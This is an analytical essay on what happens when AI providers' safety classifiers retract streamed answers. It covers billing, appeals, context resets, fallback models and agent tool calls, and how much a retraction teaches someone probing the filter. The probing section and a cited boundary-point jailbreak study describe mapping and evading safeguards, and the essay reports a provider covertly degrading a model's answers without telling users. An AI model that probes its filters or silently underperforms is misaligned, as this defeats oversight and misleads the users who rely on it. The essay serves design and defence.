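When Microsoft's filter stops an answer, the customer pays for the prompt and for every token the model generated before the stop. This applies whether Microsoft checks the text before or after sending it, so the customer apparently also pays for text the service never delivered. Microsoft's *Plan to manage costs for Azure OpenAI Service* warned in 2024 that a request that fails with a content-filter error still costs money if the service did any processing. More recently, Microsoft has told customers that status codes alone don't determine the charge and that they should rely on their invoices and meter records.

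If Anthropic blocks an answer after it has begun, the customer pays normal rates for the prompt and for everything streamed so far. If the block comes before the answer begins, Anthropic charges only in three categories: biological harm, help with competing AI models, and requests for the model's internal reasoning. As of September 2026, it measures few false positives in these categories, and it charges for these blocks to disrupt large-scale attempts to get around its safeguards. Other early blocks are free but still count against the customer's rate limits.

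Anthropic thus absorbs the cost of blocks made before the answer starts, when mistakes are more common, which seems fair. But a low false-positive rate doesn't guarantee that most of the blocks it charges for are correct, since that also depends on how common real violations are. The exemption also ends with the first word, so a security tester whom the classifier wrongly blocks 1,500 words in pays for all 1,500.

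If a fallback model takes over partway through a response, the customer pays for both attempts, even when the final response omits the first model's text. Anthropic offers a credit with most of these models, but it covers only the extra cost of loading the conversation into a second model.

Amazon's customers also pay for the filter. Under the rules in AWS's *How Amazon Bedrock Guardrails works*, when the filter blocks an answer, the customer pays for generating the answer and for checking both the prompt and the answer, even if the block was a mistake. If the filter blocks the prompt, the customer pays only for checking the prompt.

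SpaceXSI, the company behind the Grok models, charges for answers that its system judges to be violations. SpaceXSI's *Key Information* also lists a $0.05 fee for each violation caught before generation in one of its interfaces. At Grok 4.7's price of $6 per million output tokens, an 800-token answer costs about half a cent. A mistaken block before generation can therefore cost the customer about ten times as much as the answer they wanted.

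These sums are small for most users. At the same price, the text of all 1,998 mistaken retractions would cost less than $10 if each answer had 800 tokens. Long prompts cost more. A novelist who sends 150,000 tokens of earlier chapters pays up to 30 cents for the input alone, and pays again on each retry, though less if the provider still has the chapters cached.

In Google AI Studio, the more common complaint is about lost quota. Users in *Content blocked bug* objected that an answer the filter had wiped still counted as generated, and that paying users lost money too. According to *Billing*, Google doesn't charge for requests that fail with a 400 or 500 error, but they still count against quota. That exemption from charges won't help if, as the users reported, the system treats a wiped answer as a completed one.

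One participant in *Did Google AI Studio silently change safety filtering today?* suspected that blocking answers saved Google computing power. Another replied that the old practice of stopping an answer midway probably used less, because users could edit the remaining text and continue from there instead of regenerating everything. The reply is more convincing if users keep trying, since someone who loses half of their attempts needs two, on average, to get one answer.

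### Late flags and copyright

A developer can also lose legal protection because of a late flag. Microsoft's Customer Copyright Commitment applies only to customers who meet its conditions, such as keeping some filters on.

Microsoft's *Customer Copyright Commitment Required Mitigations* is firmer about late flags than the streaming guide, which warns that the commitment might not apply. Since 21 May 2024, the commitment has excluded text that the Asynchronous Filter retroactively flags as protected material. It also excludes code flagged this way, unless the customer complies with the licence Microsoft cites for it.

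A developer whose app displayed the 991 characters of "Hey Jude" would therefore have no cover for them. Erasing the lyrics promptly might limit the damage, but it wouldn't restore the cover under the terms.

The exclusion depends on the flag, and the terms make no exception for mistaken flags. Suppose the filter wrongly matches an original poem to a published one, and the publisher sues. The publisher's case may be weak, but the developer would apparently have to pay its own lawyers to prove it. Microsoft can reasonably say that the developer chose speed over a check that would have stopped delivery, but that answer is less satisfying when Microsoft's own filter made the mistake.

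### Contesting a block

The easiest way to object is to press a feedback button, which may help later users but usually does nothing for the person who presses it. OpenAI uses its thumbs-down to improve its systems and Anthropic uses "Send feedback" to narrow its filters, but neither company promises to restore the retracted answer.

OpenAI invites users to contact support if a filter repeatedly blocks a clearly harmless or authorised request, so a single lost answer doesn't seem to qualify. Someone using another company's app may also never see the request ID that OpenAI asks for. The photographer would have to complain to the app's developer and hope the developer passed the complaint on.

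Professionals whose work keeps triggering a filter can apply for looser limits in advance. Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program now has three tiers of access for security work on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Applicants must verify their identity, describe their work and attest to security controls. Anthropic offers individuals only the Defense access tier. In an earlier version of the programme, Anthropic aimed to decide on applications within two business days. The form in Anthropic's *Cyber Use Case* listed organisations with zero data retention as ineligible, which left some of the most privacy-conscious customers without this option.

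Approved users also get a better way to appeal. In an email that Fintable (2026) reproduced, Anthropic offers them a form for escalating suspected false positives and promises that staff will review the specific block. Anthropic still blocks ransomware development, even for approved users.

OpenAI's equivalent is Daybreak Access, which has two levels, Blue and Red. OpenAI says individuals need a paid plan, extra account security and a physical security key to join. One user wrote in *Trusted Access for Cyber Problem* that they had previously passed verification but failed it after being flagged for cybersecurity work. Support replied that it "can't override the result", and the user cancelled their subscription. This is only one person's account, but it shows the weakness of relying on verification as an appeal, since the verification decision may itself have no appeal.

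People whose identifiers OpenAI has blocked are in the worst position, because OpenAI "cannot currently unblock an individual identifier". A developer who thought a block was a mistake could issue the user a new identifier, but OpenAI tells developers to stop blocked users from opening new accounts, and developers can lose their own access after repeated violations. Few developers will take that risk for one customer. OpenAI blocks identifiers only for high-confidence violations, so mistakes should be rarer, but each one lasts until OpenAI changes its system.

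### Keeping, restoring and refunding

AI Studio users have asked Google for a way to save partial output. For most categories, keeping the acceptable part is the best remedy because the user doesn't have to appeal. A false alarm near the end of a long answer would then remove only one passage, and the photographer would keep the advice about his lens and ISO setting.

Deciding where the acceptable part ends is difficult. Microsoft's flag on the lyrics covered the whole text, and Anthropic sends no positions. A product that checks one sentence at a time can keep everything up to the last sentence that passed. Anthropic's instruction to discard partial output makes more sense for programs, since half a command can do something different from the whole. Prose is usually still usable when cut short, but a partial answer might include the dose of a medicine without the warning about which children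 shouldn't take it, so an app should be stricter with medical instructions.

Restoring the missing passage requires reviewing the flagged answers again. In the example, that means 2,898 answers instead of a million. At a minute each, one person could review them in about 48 hours. A service with a billion answers a day would need around 6,000 reviewers working eight-hour shifts, so it would have to limit human review to users who ask for it.

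A slower automatic check could review the rest. Suppose it clears 90% of the mistaken retractions but also 5% of the correct ones. The app would restore 1,798 harmless answers and 45 harmful ones, or about 40 to 1. That is worthwhile if the harmful ones contain swearing, but far too dangerous if any of them contains a working method for making a pathogen, because recovering 40 answers about laboratory technique doesn't compensate for releasing that method.

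This imbalance is the strongest reason to refuse restoration in the most dangerous categories. A researcher who loses a harmless answer can usually ask a colleague or open a textbook. If the reviewer wrongly restores a dangerous procedure, nobody can take it back from a reader who has saved it.

Reviewers would also struggle to judge some of this text. Only a specialist could tell whether a virology protocol is dangerous, and sometimes no one could tell from the text alone whether it is harmful. The address of a woman hiding from her former husband looks like any other address, and he can invent a good reason for wanting it.

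Mistaken retractions still harm biologists and security workers if the provider refuses to restore the text. Verification suits them better than restoration, because the provider checks the person before the model writes anything and one approval can prevent many later blocks. If a reviewer finds that a block was wrong, the provider can also admit the mistake, correct the classifier and refund the charge without returning the text.

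Refunding the text of all 2,898 retractions, including the correct ones, would cost about $14 at Grok 4.7's output price. Paying someone for 48 hours to work out who deserved a refund would cost far more.

But automatic refunds are easy to abuse under parallel filtering, because the customer receives the text before the filter retracts it. Someone could ask the model to end every answer with a phrase that triggers the filter, then save each answer as it arrives and get the money back. A monthly limit on refunds for each account would curb this abuse and still cover ordinary users who occasionally lose an answer. It would also preserve most of the deterrent that Anthropic wants from its charges.

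The provider would normally refund the developer, who holds the account. If the photographer pays the developer a fixed monthly fee, that half-cent refund doesn't help him. It would help the photographer more if the developer didn't count the lost answer against his monthly allowance.

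## What happens to the conversation and to actions already taken?

Erasing an answer from the screen changes only what the user sees. The model may still receive the withdrawn text as input when the user sends the next message. If the model was working as an agent, it may already have edited a file or sent an email.

### Where withdrawn text survives

A chat model retains nothing between messages. Each time the user writes something, the model processes the whole conversation so far, known as the context. If an app clears the photographer's screen but leaves the three sentences in the context, the model receives them again with his next message. If that message is "make that shorter", he may get a shorter version of advice he can no longer see. If the app instead clears the context but not the screen, he can ask what "open the lens wide" means, and the model will have no record of having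 written it.

Chat history, exports, memory features (notes that an app carries from one conversation to the next), phone notifications and browser extensions that translate pages can also hold copies of the retracted output. If an app summarizes long conversations, the summary may repeat withdrawn advice in new words, and a search for the original sentences won't find it.

Commands that seem to delete a conversation don't always do so. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, the `/clear` command starts a fresh conversation, but the user can resume the old one. When Claude Code summarises a conversation, the original messages stay in the session's transcript, where the model can still refer to them. Keeping old messages helps a programmer who cleared the wrong session, but it would make these features a poor way to remove the address of a woman in hiding.

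A saved fragment might also trigger another block. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes classifiers that read memory as well as the latest message. If an app stores a flagged passage in memory and then withdraws the answer, the passage could trip the same classifier in a new conversation about something else, and the user would have no idea why.

A developer can delete any copy that it controls and can trace to the withdrawn answer, but not an export on the user's laptop.

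### Why Anthropic requires a reset

When a classifier blocks a streamed answer and no second model takes over, Anthropic requires the developer to discard the partial output and reset the context. The developer can remove the turn that triggered the block, rephrase it, or clear the whole history. Without a reset, the refusals continue because the refused content is still in the history and triggers the block again when the conversation is sent to the same model (Bricken, Murag and Grace, 2026, *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*).

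This can seem absurd to the user. In *Opus 4.7 "blocked under Anthropic's Usage Policy"*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, someone building a work scheduler for an assembly line complained that their last refused prompt was "hello!". A reply on behalf of Cursor explained that the filter checks the full chat context and the codebase. Something other than the greeting probably triggered the refusal.

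Anthropic's sample code clears the entire conversation history. This is safe, but a photographer who has spent an hour planning a wedding shoot would lose the whole plan over one sentence about "killing the lights". Removing a single turn preserves more of the conversation, but it works only if the developer removes the right one, and the trigger may be a file the user uploaded ten messages earlier. A reasonable compromise is to remove the latest exchange first and clear everything only if the block happens again. In either case, the app should tell the user what has been removed from the model's context.

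Clearing the history may not help when the classifier blocks output over a suspected attempt to extract the model's internal reasoning. The wording that caused the block may be in the developer's instructions or a tool description, both of which the program sends with every conversation. Anthropic tells developers to change the prompt in these cases, which the user can't do.

### When a second model continues the answer

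Anthropic gives a different reason for discarding the partial text, which is that developers should treat it as incomplete. That reason no longer applies if another model finishes the answer, so whether the photographer's three sentences are discarded depends on the setup.

| Setup | What happens to the three sentences |
|---|---|
| Streaming, no fallback model | The app should discard them |
| Streaming, fallback model available | They stay, and the fallback model continues from them |
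| Streaming, fallback model overloaded | The app receives a refusal and should discard them |
| Not streaming, fallback model available | He never sees them, and the fallback model starts afresh |

The rules make sense for the program. When the response is streamed, the user has already read the opening, so the fallback model continues from there instead of starting over. Without streaming, the user has read nothing yet, so the fallback model can write a whole answer. But a user who tried twice could see the same sentences kept the first time and removed the second because the fallback model was busy.

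The rules also do little to protect a reader from dangerous text already on the screen. If the flagged text gives a wrong dose, a continuation leaves it there and finishes the answer. The fallback model might correct the dose or build on the error. A developer who wants the dangerous text off the screen has to remove it separately, even though Anthropic's stream treats it as valid.

Bricken and colleagues' promise that "Nothing streamed is ever discarded" in a fallback holds for the prose but not for everything else in the response. Anthropic has the developer leave out some of the model's reasoning and requests to use software tools when sending the conversation back for the next turn. The handoff marker divides the response at the point where the fallback occurred.

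| Part of the response | Next turn | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Text before the marker | Keep | The continuation depends on it |
| The marker | Keep, in exactly the same place | The API uses its position to check the reasoning on either side |
| The first model's reasoning | Drop | Another model's reasoning can break the next request |
| A call to a tool that the developer's program runs | Drop | A call cut off midway is unreadable |
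| A call to a tool that Anthropic runs | Keep only with its result | A call without a result is unfinished |
| Everything after the last marker | Keep | It belongs to the model that finished the answer |

Developers who arrange the fallback themselves can also continue from the partial text. Bricken and colleagues warn them not to paste it into the history as a completed answer. Anthropic instead sends the refusal with a token that lets the second model continue where the first one stopped. The token expires after five minutes, according to Anthropic's *Fallback credit*.

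### The one-hour routing record

After a fallback, the next question would probably trigger the same block, because the flagged request is still in the context. To avoid this, Anthropic records which model took over and sends later turns straight to it.

The record contains the model's name and a hash of the conversation up to that point. A hash is a short fingerprint computed from text. The same text always produces the same hash, but nobody can recover the text from it. When the next request arrives, Anthropic can hash its opening part and look for a match, so it doesn't need to store the messages for this purpose. If the developer edits the flagged message, the hash should no longer match, and the request goes to the original model again.

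Anthropic keeps the record for about an hour, limits it to the customer's organisation, and warns that the routing may fail at any time. So if the photographer returns more than an hour later and asks about tripods, the API may try the first model again. Its classifier would then block the earlier conversation again, and the app would show a model-switch notice under the tripod question. Adding that something earlier in the conversation could be the cause would make the notice less confusing.

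### Tool calls that ran before the block

An agent acts by writing tool calls, which are structured requests such as "send this message to this address". A program carries out each call and returns the result to the model. If the moderation layer later deletes the call from the conversation, the message stays sent, but the model no longer has a record of sending it and is more likely to send it again.

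Anthropic's rule for dropping tool calls is safe only if the developer's program hasn't run them yet. When a streamed response falls back to a second model, that model receives the partial text but none of the tool calls. Suppose the first model completes a call to send an invoice, the program sends it immediately, and the classifier then ends the response. The second model has no record of the invoice and may well issue the same call again. A program should wait until the response has ended without a block before it runs any tool calls.

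Claude Code follows a different rule when a server error or lost connection cuts off a response. If a tool call is already complete, Claude Code runs it and continues from the result rather than repeating the request, which could execute the call twice. A failure like this gives no reason to distrust the call, but after a classifier's block, the completed call may be what triggered the block. When the output filter stops a response, Claude Code repeats the request once, but only if the model hadn't finished reasoning or started any text or tool call.

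Tools that run on Anthropic's servers, such as web search, can finish while the response is still streaming. A developer who retries with the token must then continue from the partial response, so that the completed calls don't run again. Some requests can't be continued, such as those that force the answer into a fixed format. In that case the developer has to start over, and Anthropic runs the tools again and charges for both runs.

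Holding tool calls back is simpler than sorting out duplicates. Cisco documents a gateway that, when blocking is on, holds back the first kilobyte or so of text, checks it, and then scans again each time at least 500 more characters arrive, while the user reads. But it doesn't release any part of a tool call until the stream has ended and the call has passed inspection. The delay does little harm because no program can run half a call and nobody is waiting to read one, so this is a much better tradeoff than holding back a whole answer.

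Developers can also have the program ask the user before it acts. OpenAI's *Building Voice Agents* describes how a developer can mark a tool as needing approval, so that the program pauses before each call. But the toolkit also lets the developer reuse one approval for the rest of the session, which is risky for sending money, though fine for looking up the weather.

### Which actions can an app reverse?

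Claude Code can undo some of its own work. It saves a checkpoint of the files before each prompt, and the user can return to any of the 100 most recent. Checkpoints cover edits made with its file-editing tools, but not changes made by shell commands, most edits by subagents (helper agents that the main one starts), or anything outside the session's files. Anthropic's *Rewind file changes with checkpointing* gives `sed -i`, a common command that replaces text in files, as an example of a command whose changes aren't captured.

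The user can restore the files, the conversation, or both. Restoring only one creates a mismatch like the one between the screen and the model's context, but with more serious consequences. If the user restores only the files, the model continues as if its edits were still there. Restoring only the conversation leaves the edits in place, but the model has no record of having made them.

When a user interrupts a voice assistant built on Google's *Live API*, the API sends a cancellation message listing the tool calls that "should not have been executed", so that the app can try to reverse their effects. Google sends this message only when the user interrupts. A similar list would be more valuable after a safety block, because the user may not know that the agent was doing anything wrong.

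When a classifier flags an agent's output, the app usually shouldn't reverse the agent's actions automatically. When violations are rare, most flags can be false alarms, and automatic reversal would then destroy good work. The user may also have changed the same file in the meantime. It makes more sense to freeze the agent, list what it has done and let the user choose what to reverse. However, if an action is still causing harm, the app should stop the harm before consulting the user. For example, if the agent has just made a folder of medical records public, the app should first make the folder private.

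Freezing one agent may not freeze the others. Bricken and colleagues explain that only the agent that received the refusal moves to the fallback model, while the rest of the session continues as before. A helper agent that already has the blocked agent's half-finished plan could keep carrying it out.

The user also needs to know that the work stopped. Anthropic's Managed Agents service ends a refused turn and leaves the session idle, sometimes with the same stop reason as a normal finish. An app that checks only the stop reason could report a half-done job as complete.

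### An agent blocked halfway through a job

Suppose the photographer asks an agent to move his website to a new address. The agent has checkpoints like Claude Code's, and its developer uses Anthropic's API. The last of his four steps is to test whether the password on his clients' galleries is easy to guess. The test is a sensible precaution on his own site, but it looks like an attack, and a cybersecurity classifier stops the agent as it writes the fourth tool call.

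| Step | State when the block comes | Can the app undo it? |
|---|---|---|
| Change the address in the site's settings, using the editing tool | Done | Yes, from a checkpoint |
| Update 40 gallery links with `sed -i` | Done | Only from a separate backup |
| Email a couple the new link to their photos | Sent | No |
| Test the gallery password | Call cut off before it could run | Nothing to undo |

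Pressing undo would make things worse, because the checkpoint would restore the old address in the settings but leave the 40 links pointing to the new one. The new link in the couple's inbox might also stop working. Leaving the first three steps in place gives him a working site with an untested password.

If the developer copied Anthropic's sample code and cleared the history, and the photographer types "finish the move", the model may start from the first step and email the couple again. If a fallback model takes over instead, the first three calls and their results are still in the history, because those responses ended normally. The half-written fourth call is gone, and the fallback model can run the test, decline, or be blocked too.

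The developer can prevent the second email by having the program keep its own list of completed actions. After a reset, it puts that list at the start of the new conversation. An entry such as "emailed the couple at 14:05" tells the model what it needs to know without bringing back the password request. The same list can supply the notice:

"An automatic check stopped the password test before it ran. The agent had already changed the site's address, updated 40 gallery links and emailed the couple. We haven't undone any of this."

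### Speech can't be erased

A voice app can't retract a sentence the user has already heard, but a filter has more time to check speech than text because people listen more slowly than they read. OpenAI says a model usually generates the transcript faster than the app can speak it, and its toolkit for voice agents checks the transcript every 100 characters by default.

As a rough estimate, 100 characters are about 19 words, which take nearly 8 seconds to say at 2.5 words a second. A model that writes 50 tokens a second produces them in half a second. If the check takes another second, the listener has heard about four words when the flag arrives, and the app can drop the other 15 before they are spoken. This won't protect a short secret at the start of an answer, such as a house number, and with a slower model or check, the listener would hear more before the flag arrives.

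The app must also stop the sound. Pydantic, which makes a toolkit for building agents, warns that stopping the model may not stop the voice, because the provider produces audio well ahead of playback. Some of that audio may be on its way to the browser, and some may be waiting inside it. A safety stop has to clear both, or the assistant will keep reading out the flagged answer after the model has stopped.

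Current tools for cutting off speech are mainly designed for users who interrupt. OpenAI's *Realtime conversations* explains how to remove the part of an answer that the user didn't hear, so that the model can respond sensibly to "what was that last thing?" OpenAI's server tracks how much audio has played on phone calls and on WebRTC connections, which are usually used for browsers. On a WebSocket connection, the developer's program must report where the audio was cut off, for example at 1,500 milliseconds.

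No one can tell from that figure exactly which words the user heard, because OpenAI can't align the transcript precisely with the audio. An interrupted answer therefore ends up without an exact transcript. In *RealTime API interruptions don't properly trim the transcript*, a developer reported in 2024 that an earlier version often kept 5 to 10 seconds of unheard speech in the transcript, and the model carried on as if it had said all of it. According to Google's *Gemini Live API reference*, the session history after an interruption keeps whatever the server had already sent to the app, even if the app hadn't played all of it.

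These rules don't suit a safety stop very well. Cutting an answer at the point of interruption leaves the spoken part in the context, and that part may be what the classifier flagged. A developer can delete the whole answer from the history instead, but then the model can't explain what the user just heard. Replacing the answer with a short neutral note, such as "part of a spoken answer about medicine was withdrawn", would let the model respond to a question about it without repeating the text.

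The system should also read the notice aloud, because a father measuring out medicine with his phone on the kitchen counter won't see a message on the screen.

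## How much does a retraction teach someone probing the filter?

After a visible retraction, someone probing the filter has seen the text they asked for and knows that the filter flagged it. Knowing what triggers the filter helps them with the next attempt. The retraction also confirms that the model itself did not refuse the request.

A provider can't recover text that someone has saved, but it can limit what it reveals about the filter's verdict. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* names the kinds of tools the company uses to find violations, including classifiers, reasoning models and blocklists. The company's guide to cybersecurity checks doesn't give the thresholds, and the `cyber_policy` error doesn't vary with the details of the request.

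### Counting the bits

Information theory sets a ceiling on what any signal can reveal. Its unit is the bit, the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. For a signal with N possible outcomes:

maximum information in bits = log₂ N

| What a prober can see | Possible outcomes | Maximum information |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the filter acted | 2 | 1 bit |
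| Anthropic's refusal category | 7 | 2.8 bits |
| Microsoft's severity ratings | 256 | 8 bits |
| An exact stopping point within 1,000 characters | 1,000 | About 10 bits |
| An Anthropic category plus an exact stopping point | 6,001 | 12.6 bits |

Anthropic's seven outcomes are its five named categories, a refusal with no named category, and no refusal. Microsoft rates four kinds of harm at four levels each, giving 4 × 4 × 4 × 4 combinations. The last row includes six kinds of refusal, each at any of 1,000 possible positions, plus no refusal.

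Real signals carry less than these maximums because some outcomes are much likelier than others. In the earlier example of a million answers and 2,898 retractions, learning whether a randomly chosen answer was retracted yields only about 0.03 bits on average. But someone probing the filter will concentrate on cases where the outcome is uncertain, so designers should plan for the maximum.

The bits add up over repeated attempts. Picking out one possibility from a million takes at least 20 yes-or-no results, 8 results with seven possible outcomes each, or 2 exact positions out of 1,000. A real classifier has far more than a million possible boundaries, so mapping one would take many more attempts, but the ratios still show how much a coarse notice slows an attacker. Removing the category multiplies the minimum number of attempts by at most 2.8, and removing both the category and an exact position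 multiplies it by up to 12.6. That slows a person typing by hand, but an automated attack can send more requests.

The withdrawn text leaks much more than the exact stopping point does. The information theorist Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that printed English carries roughly one bit per letter. At that rate, 1,000 characters of retracted text contain about 100 times as much information as the stopping point. If the text is dangerous, checking it before release matters far more than the wording of the notice.

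### Who learns something from a category?

Honest users learn more from seeing the category of a block than most attackers do. Someone who asks for malware already expects the category to be cyber harm, so seeing it teaches them almost nothing beyond the fact that they were blocked. The forensic engineers whose forklift searches kept failing had no reason to expect a violence filter, and they would have understood what was wrong if they had seen the word "violence".

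Users may be able to infer the category even if they aren't told it. In the Claude apps, a biology request that Anthropic blocks on Fable 5.1 currently goes to Opus 5, while an offensive cybersecurity request goes to Opus 4.8, so users can tell the likely category from the model label on the new answer. Removing the label would prevent this, but users would no longer know which model they were relying on.

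OpenAI has moved towards vaguer notices. In June 2026, it listed "Your conversations have multiple flags for possible cybersecurity risk" and a similar message about biological safety as older wording. The newer message, "This content can't be shown", hides the risk area and the fact that flags have accumulated. Hiding the area makes little difference to a prober who knows what they asked for, but it deprives an honest researcher of a clue about which part of a question caused the problem.

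OpenAI partly makes up for this with general advice on its help page. It suggests that people whose requests are allowed make them narrower, and that security workers focus on a defensive outcome and leave out exploit details they don't need. Because everyone gets the same advice, it doesn't reveal why the filter blocked a particular answer.

Severity ratings are riskier to reveal than categories. A rating that moves between low, medium and high can show a prober whether an edit brought the text closer to the limit. The photographer gains nothing from learning that his advice scored "medium" for violence. Microsoft gives these ratings to developers, who can keep them off the user's screen, but hiding them won't help if the prober is a developer.

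### Does silence hide anything?

Silently erasing output doesn't hide the retraction from anyone watching, and a recording shows the last character that arrived. A vague notice doesn't hide it either, because the user has already seen the output stop.

Checking text before release reveals less about what triggered the filter. If an app releases text in 50-character pieces, a stop can fall in only 20 places within 1,000 characters, so its position gives a prober at most 4.3 bits of information. If the app holds back the whole answer, the position reveals nothing. Microsoft's parallel filter also obscures the position by reporting what the company calls "low-granularity" offsets, but the text is already on the screen by then. Letting a flagged answer continue to disguise where the problem began would not be worthwhile, because it would expose even more text.

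When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it silently downgraded the model's help with work on frontier language models, which hid the filter's verdict from users. Willison (2026) quoted the model's safety documentation, which listed methods including modifying the prompt and adjusting the model's internal workings. Anthropic estimated that the downgrades would affect about 0.03% of traffic.

*Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have ‘Sabotaged’ AI Researchers Using Claude* (Willison, 2026) reproduces the statement in which Anthropic explained its reasoning after the backlash. Anthropic said that a visible safeguard takes time to build because it has to withstand probing by outsiders, while an invisible one could be targeted more narrowly and shipped quickly with few false positives. It now calls its choice of the invisible safeguard "the wrong tradeoff". *Anthropic walks back covert capability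 limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reports the company's warning that users may see more false positives while it refines the visible version.

*Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards* (2026) gives the best case for secrecy. Many automated attacks rely on feedback from each attempt, and a slightly worse answer is much harder to interpret than a block message. But it also points out that users can't report false positives they can't see, so the company loses a way to correct its filter, which could grow broader without anyone noticing. One commenter was checking the mathematics in a published paper when Anthropic visibly switched them to Opus 4.8, and said they would not have known without the notice.

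One question in the essay is why, if silence works, Anthropic didn't also use it for cybersecurity. One good reason is that silence could harm defenders. A programmer who asks for a security review and receives a deliberately weak one may conclude that the software is safe. After an open refusal, they would at least look for another reviewer.

Silently weakening an answer is an option only before the user has read the original, and by the time of a retraction, they already have.

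### Making repeated attempts harder

Since every block reveals something, providers also try to limit how many a prober can collect. *Boundary Point Jailbreaking of Black-Box LLMs* (2026) presents a new class of attacks on deployed safeguards and concludes that an effective defence requires monitoring batches of interactions, because checking each one alone isn't enough. At least six weeks before publication, the researchers notified the two companies whose systems they had tested, and they didn't release the attack text or code.

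Anthropic bills for some requests that it blocks before any output, because charging for blocks makes large probing campaigns more expensive. Its sample refusal has 412 input tokens, so at an assumed price of $10 per million tokens, 100,000 such blocks would cost $412. That might put off a hobbyist but not a government or a rival company. Cybersecurity blocks at that stage are free, so the charge doesn't deter probing there.

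OpenAI's delayed streaming does more, because it reduces what each attempt reveals. When OpenAI suspects a user, it can finish its checks before releasing any text. If the answer fails, the user learns that it was blocked but doesn't see the text or where it would have been cut off. The delay may reveal to the user that OpenAI suspects them, but withholding the text seems worth that risk.

The provider needs a stable identifier to connect one person's attempts. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* recommends a hashed username or email address, or a session ID for people who haven't logged in. A session ID links only the activity within one session. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes such identifiers to OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so a provider can act against one user without cutting off everyone on the same app.

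OpenAI's penalties increase with repetition. Under its GPT-5 rules, an organisation that repeatedly reaches high risk thresholds receives errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the organisation loses access to the model. For cybersecurity models, OpenAI may temporarily suspend a whole organisation that doesn't supply user identifiers. If the organisation does supply them, OpenAI may suspend only the affected user, after human review and warnings. Customers who think a suspension is mistaken can ask support to restore access before the seven-day period ends.

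Human review matters because innocent people get flagged too. Suppose a filter wrongly flags 0.2% of harmless answers at random. People who receive 1,000 harmless answers will have two flagged on average, but about 5% of them will have five or more, and an automatic ban after five flags would remove them. The forensic engineers would reach five flags much sooner, because their mistaken blocks aren't random. Retrying a blocked request can also look like probing, even when the user is following OpenAI's advice to narrow it.

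Providers can also make a prober's earlier findings less useful by changing the filter. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* describes how the company trained an improved classifier after someone reported a way around the old one. What a prober had learned about the old classifier might not apply to the new one.

Random variation has a similar effect. If a yes-or-no result is wrong one time in ten, it carries at most about half a bit of information. But adding errors on purpose would be a poor defence, because some would let harmful answers through and others would remove harmless ones.

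### When someone else triggers the block

A third party can use a predictable trigger to interrupt someone else's session. Anthropic's classifiers also check files and web search results, so the text that causes a block may come from someone who isn't in the conversation. A fixed list of forbidden words or names is especially easy to abuse this way, as the name "David Mayer" showed by reliably stopping ChatGPT. A classifier that considers context should be harder to exploit, though it can still make mistakes.

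If the provider knows the problem came from a particular file or web page, the app should name it. The user can then remove that source and carry on instead of rewriting a harmless question. The outsider normally doesn't see the notice, so naming the source gives them little help.

### Which details are worth showing?

| Detail | Value to an honest user | Gain to a prober | Show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
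| An automatic check removed the text | They know it wasn't a technical fault | Little, if they watched it disappear | Yes |
| A broad category | They can tell what kind of problem the filter suspected | Usually little, because they know what they asked for | Yes |
| Which paragraph the app removed | They know what not to rely on | Little, if they saved the stream | Yes |
| The file or web page involved | They can leave it out | Some, if they supplied it themselves | Usually |
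| A warning that the account is at risk | They can contest a mistake before losing access | They know the provider has noticed them | Yes, without the exact limit |
| A score or severity level | Almost none | They can compare attempts | No |
| The exact phrase that triggered the block | They could reword it | They learn part of the rule directly | No |

The exact phrase that triggered the filter is the hardest detail to withhold. If the photographer learned that the filter had reacted to "shoot", he would understand the mistake at once, and no one could do much harm with that information. But the provider can't safely promise to name the phrase when the subject is a pathogen or a cyberattack, and deciding case by case would require another judgement about which triggers are harmless. It is safer to give the user a broad category and a random reference number. The number reveals nothing about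 the filter, but support staff can use it to find the case and decide how much more to explain.

Verification can spare some professionals, such as virologists, from having to learn what the public filter blocks. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program gives verified organisations access to its most capable models for internal research.

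## What should be recorded, and for how long?

A product that withdraws text should keep a record of what the user received, what was withdrawn and why. It rarely needs to keep the withdrawn text for longer than about a month. It can keep the times, the category and the outcome for longer because they reveal much less about the user.

### Why the final conversation isn't enough

Suppose the photographer's app replaces the three sentences with "Sorry, I can't help with that" and saves only what remains on the screen. The log will show a question about lighting and what looks like the model's refusal. It won't show that the model answered, that the photographer received 26 words, or that a separate program flagged them. If he then typed "why would I kill the lights?", his message would make no sense in the log.

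The father has more to lose. If he says the app gave him the wrong dose and the log contains only a refusal, he will seem to be mistaken or lying.

Saving everything the model generated can cause the opposite error, a record that includes text the user never saw. When an app holds back a whole answer, the server has all four sentences even though the photographer saw none.

The record should list events in order and never overwrite them. A reviewer who later decides that the flag was wrong should add an entry and leave the earlier ones unchanged.

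### Ten fields

Here is a record for the photographer's answer, with invented scores and times.

| Field | Entry | What it settles |
|---|---|---|
| Text sent | Three sentences, 133 characters | What he could have read |
| Part withdrawn | Characters 1 to 133, after a flag on 85 to 133 | Whether harmless text went too |
| Time of sending | 20:14:07.5 to 20:14:08.3 | When he could start reading |
| Time of withdrawal | 20:14:08.4 | How quickly the app reacted |
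| Classifier version | Output check 3.2 | Which program made the decision |
| Score and threshold | 0.81, against a limit of 0.70 | How close the decision was |
| Category | Violence | What the classifier suspected |
| Notice shown | The exact wording | What the app told him |
| Confirmation from the phone | Screen cleared after 4.9 seconds | How long he had to read |
| Later review | Flag mistaken, charge refunded | Whether anyone corrected the error |

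The record should include both the range of text that was flagged and the range that was withdrawn. If the flag covers one sentence but the app withdraws three, a reviewer needs both ranges to tell that two sentences disappeared only because they were next to the flagged one.

The score is of little use without the threshold, and both are of little use without the classifier's version. A newer version might score the same sentence 0.2, which would show that the provider has since fixed the problem, but not that the original decision followed the rules at the time.

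The record developers are most likely to skip is the phone's confirmation that it erased the text. Based on the server's times alone, the text would seem to have been visible for 0.9 seconds, long enough to read about four words at 4 words a second. But reception in the hall is poor, so the instruction to erase arrives late and the text stays up for 4.9 seconds. In that time he could have read about 20 of the 26 words. The phone should report how long the text was visible, rather than the times it appeared and disappeared, since its clock may be wrong.

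If no confirmation arrives, the entry should be "unknown". The phone may have erased the text and then lost its connection, or never received the instruction. Someone who has altered the app could also send a false confirmation, so a confirmation doesn't prove that no copy survives.

### Who can fill it in?

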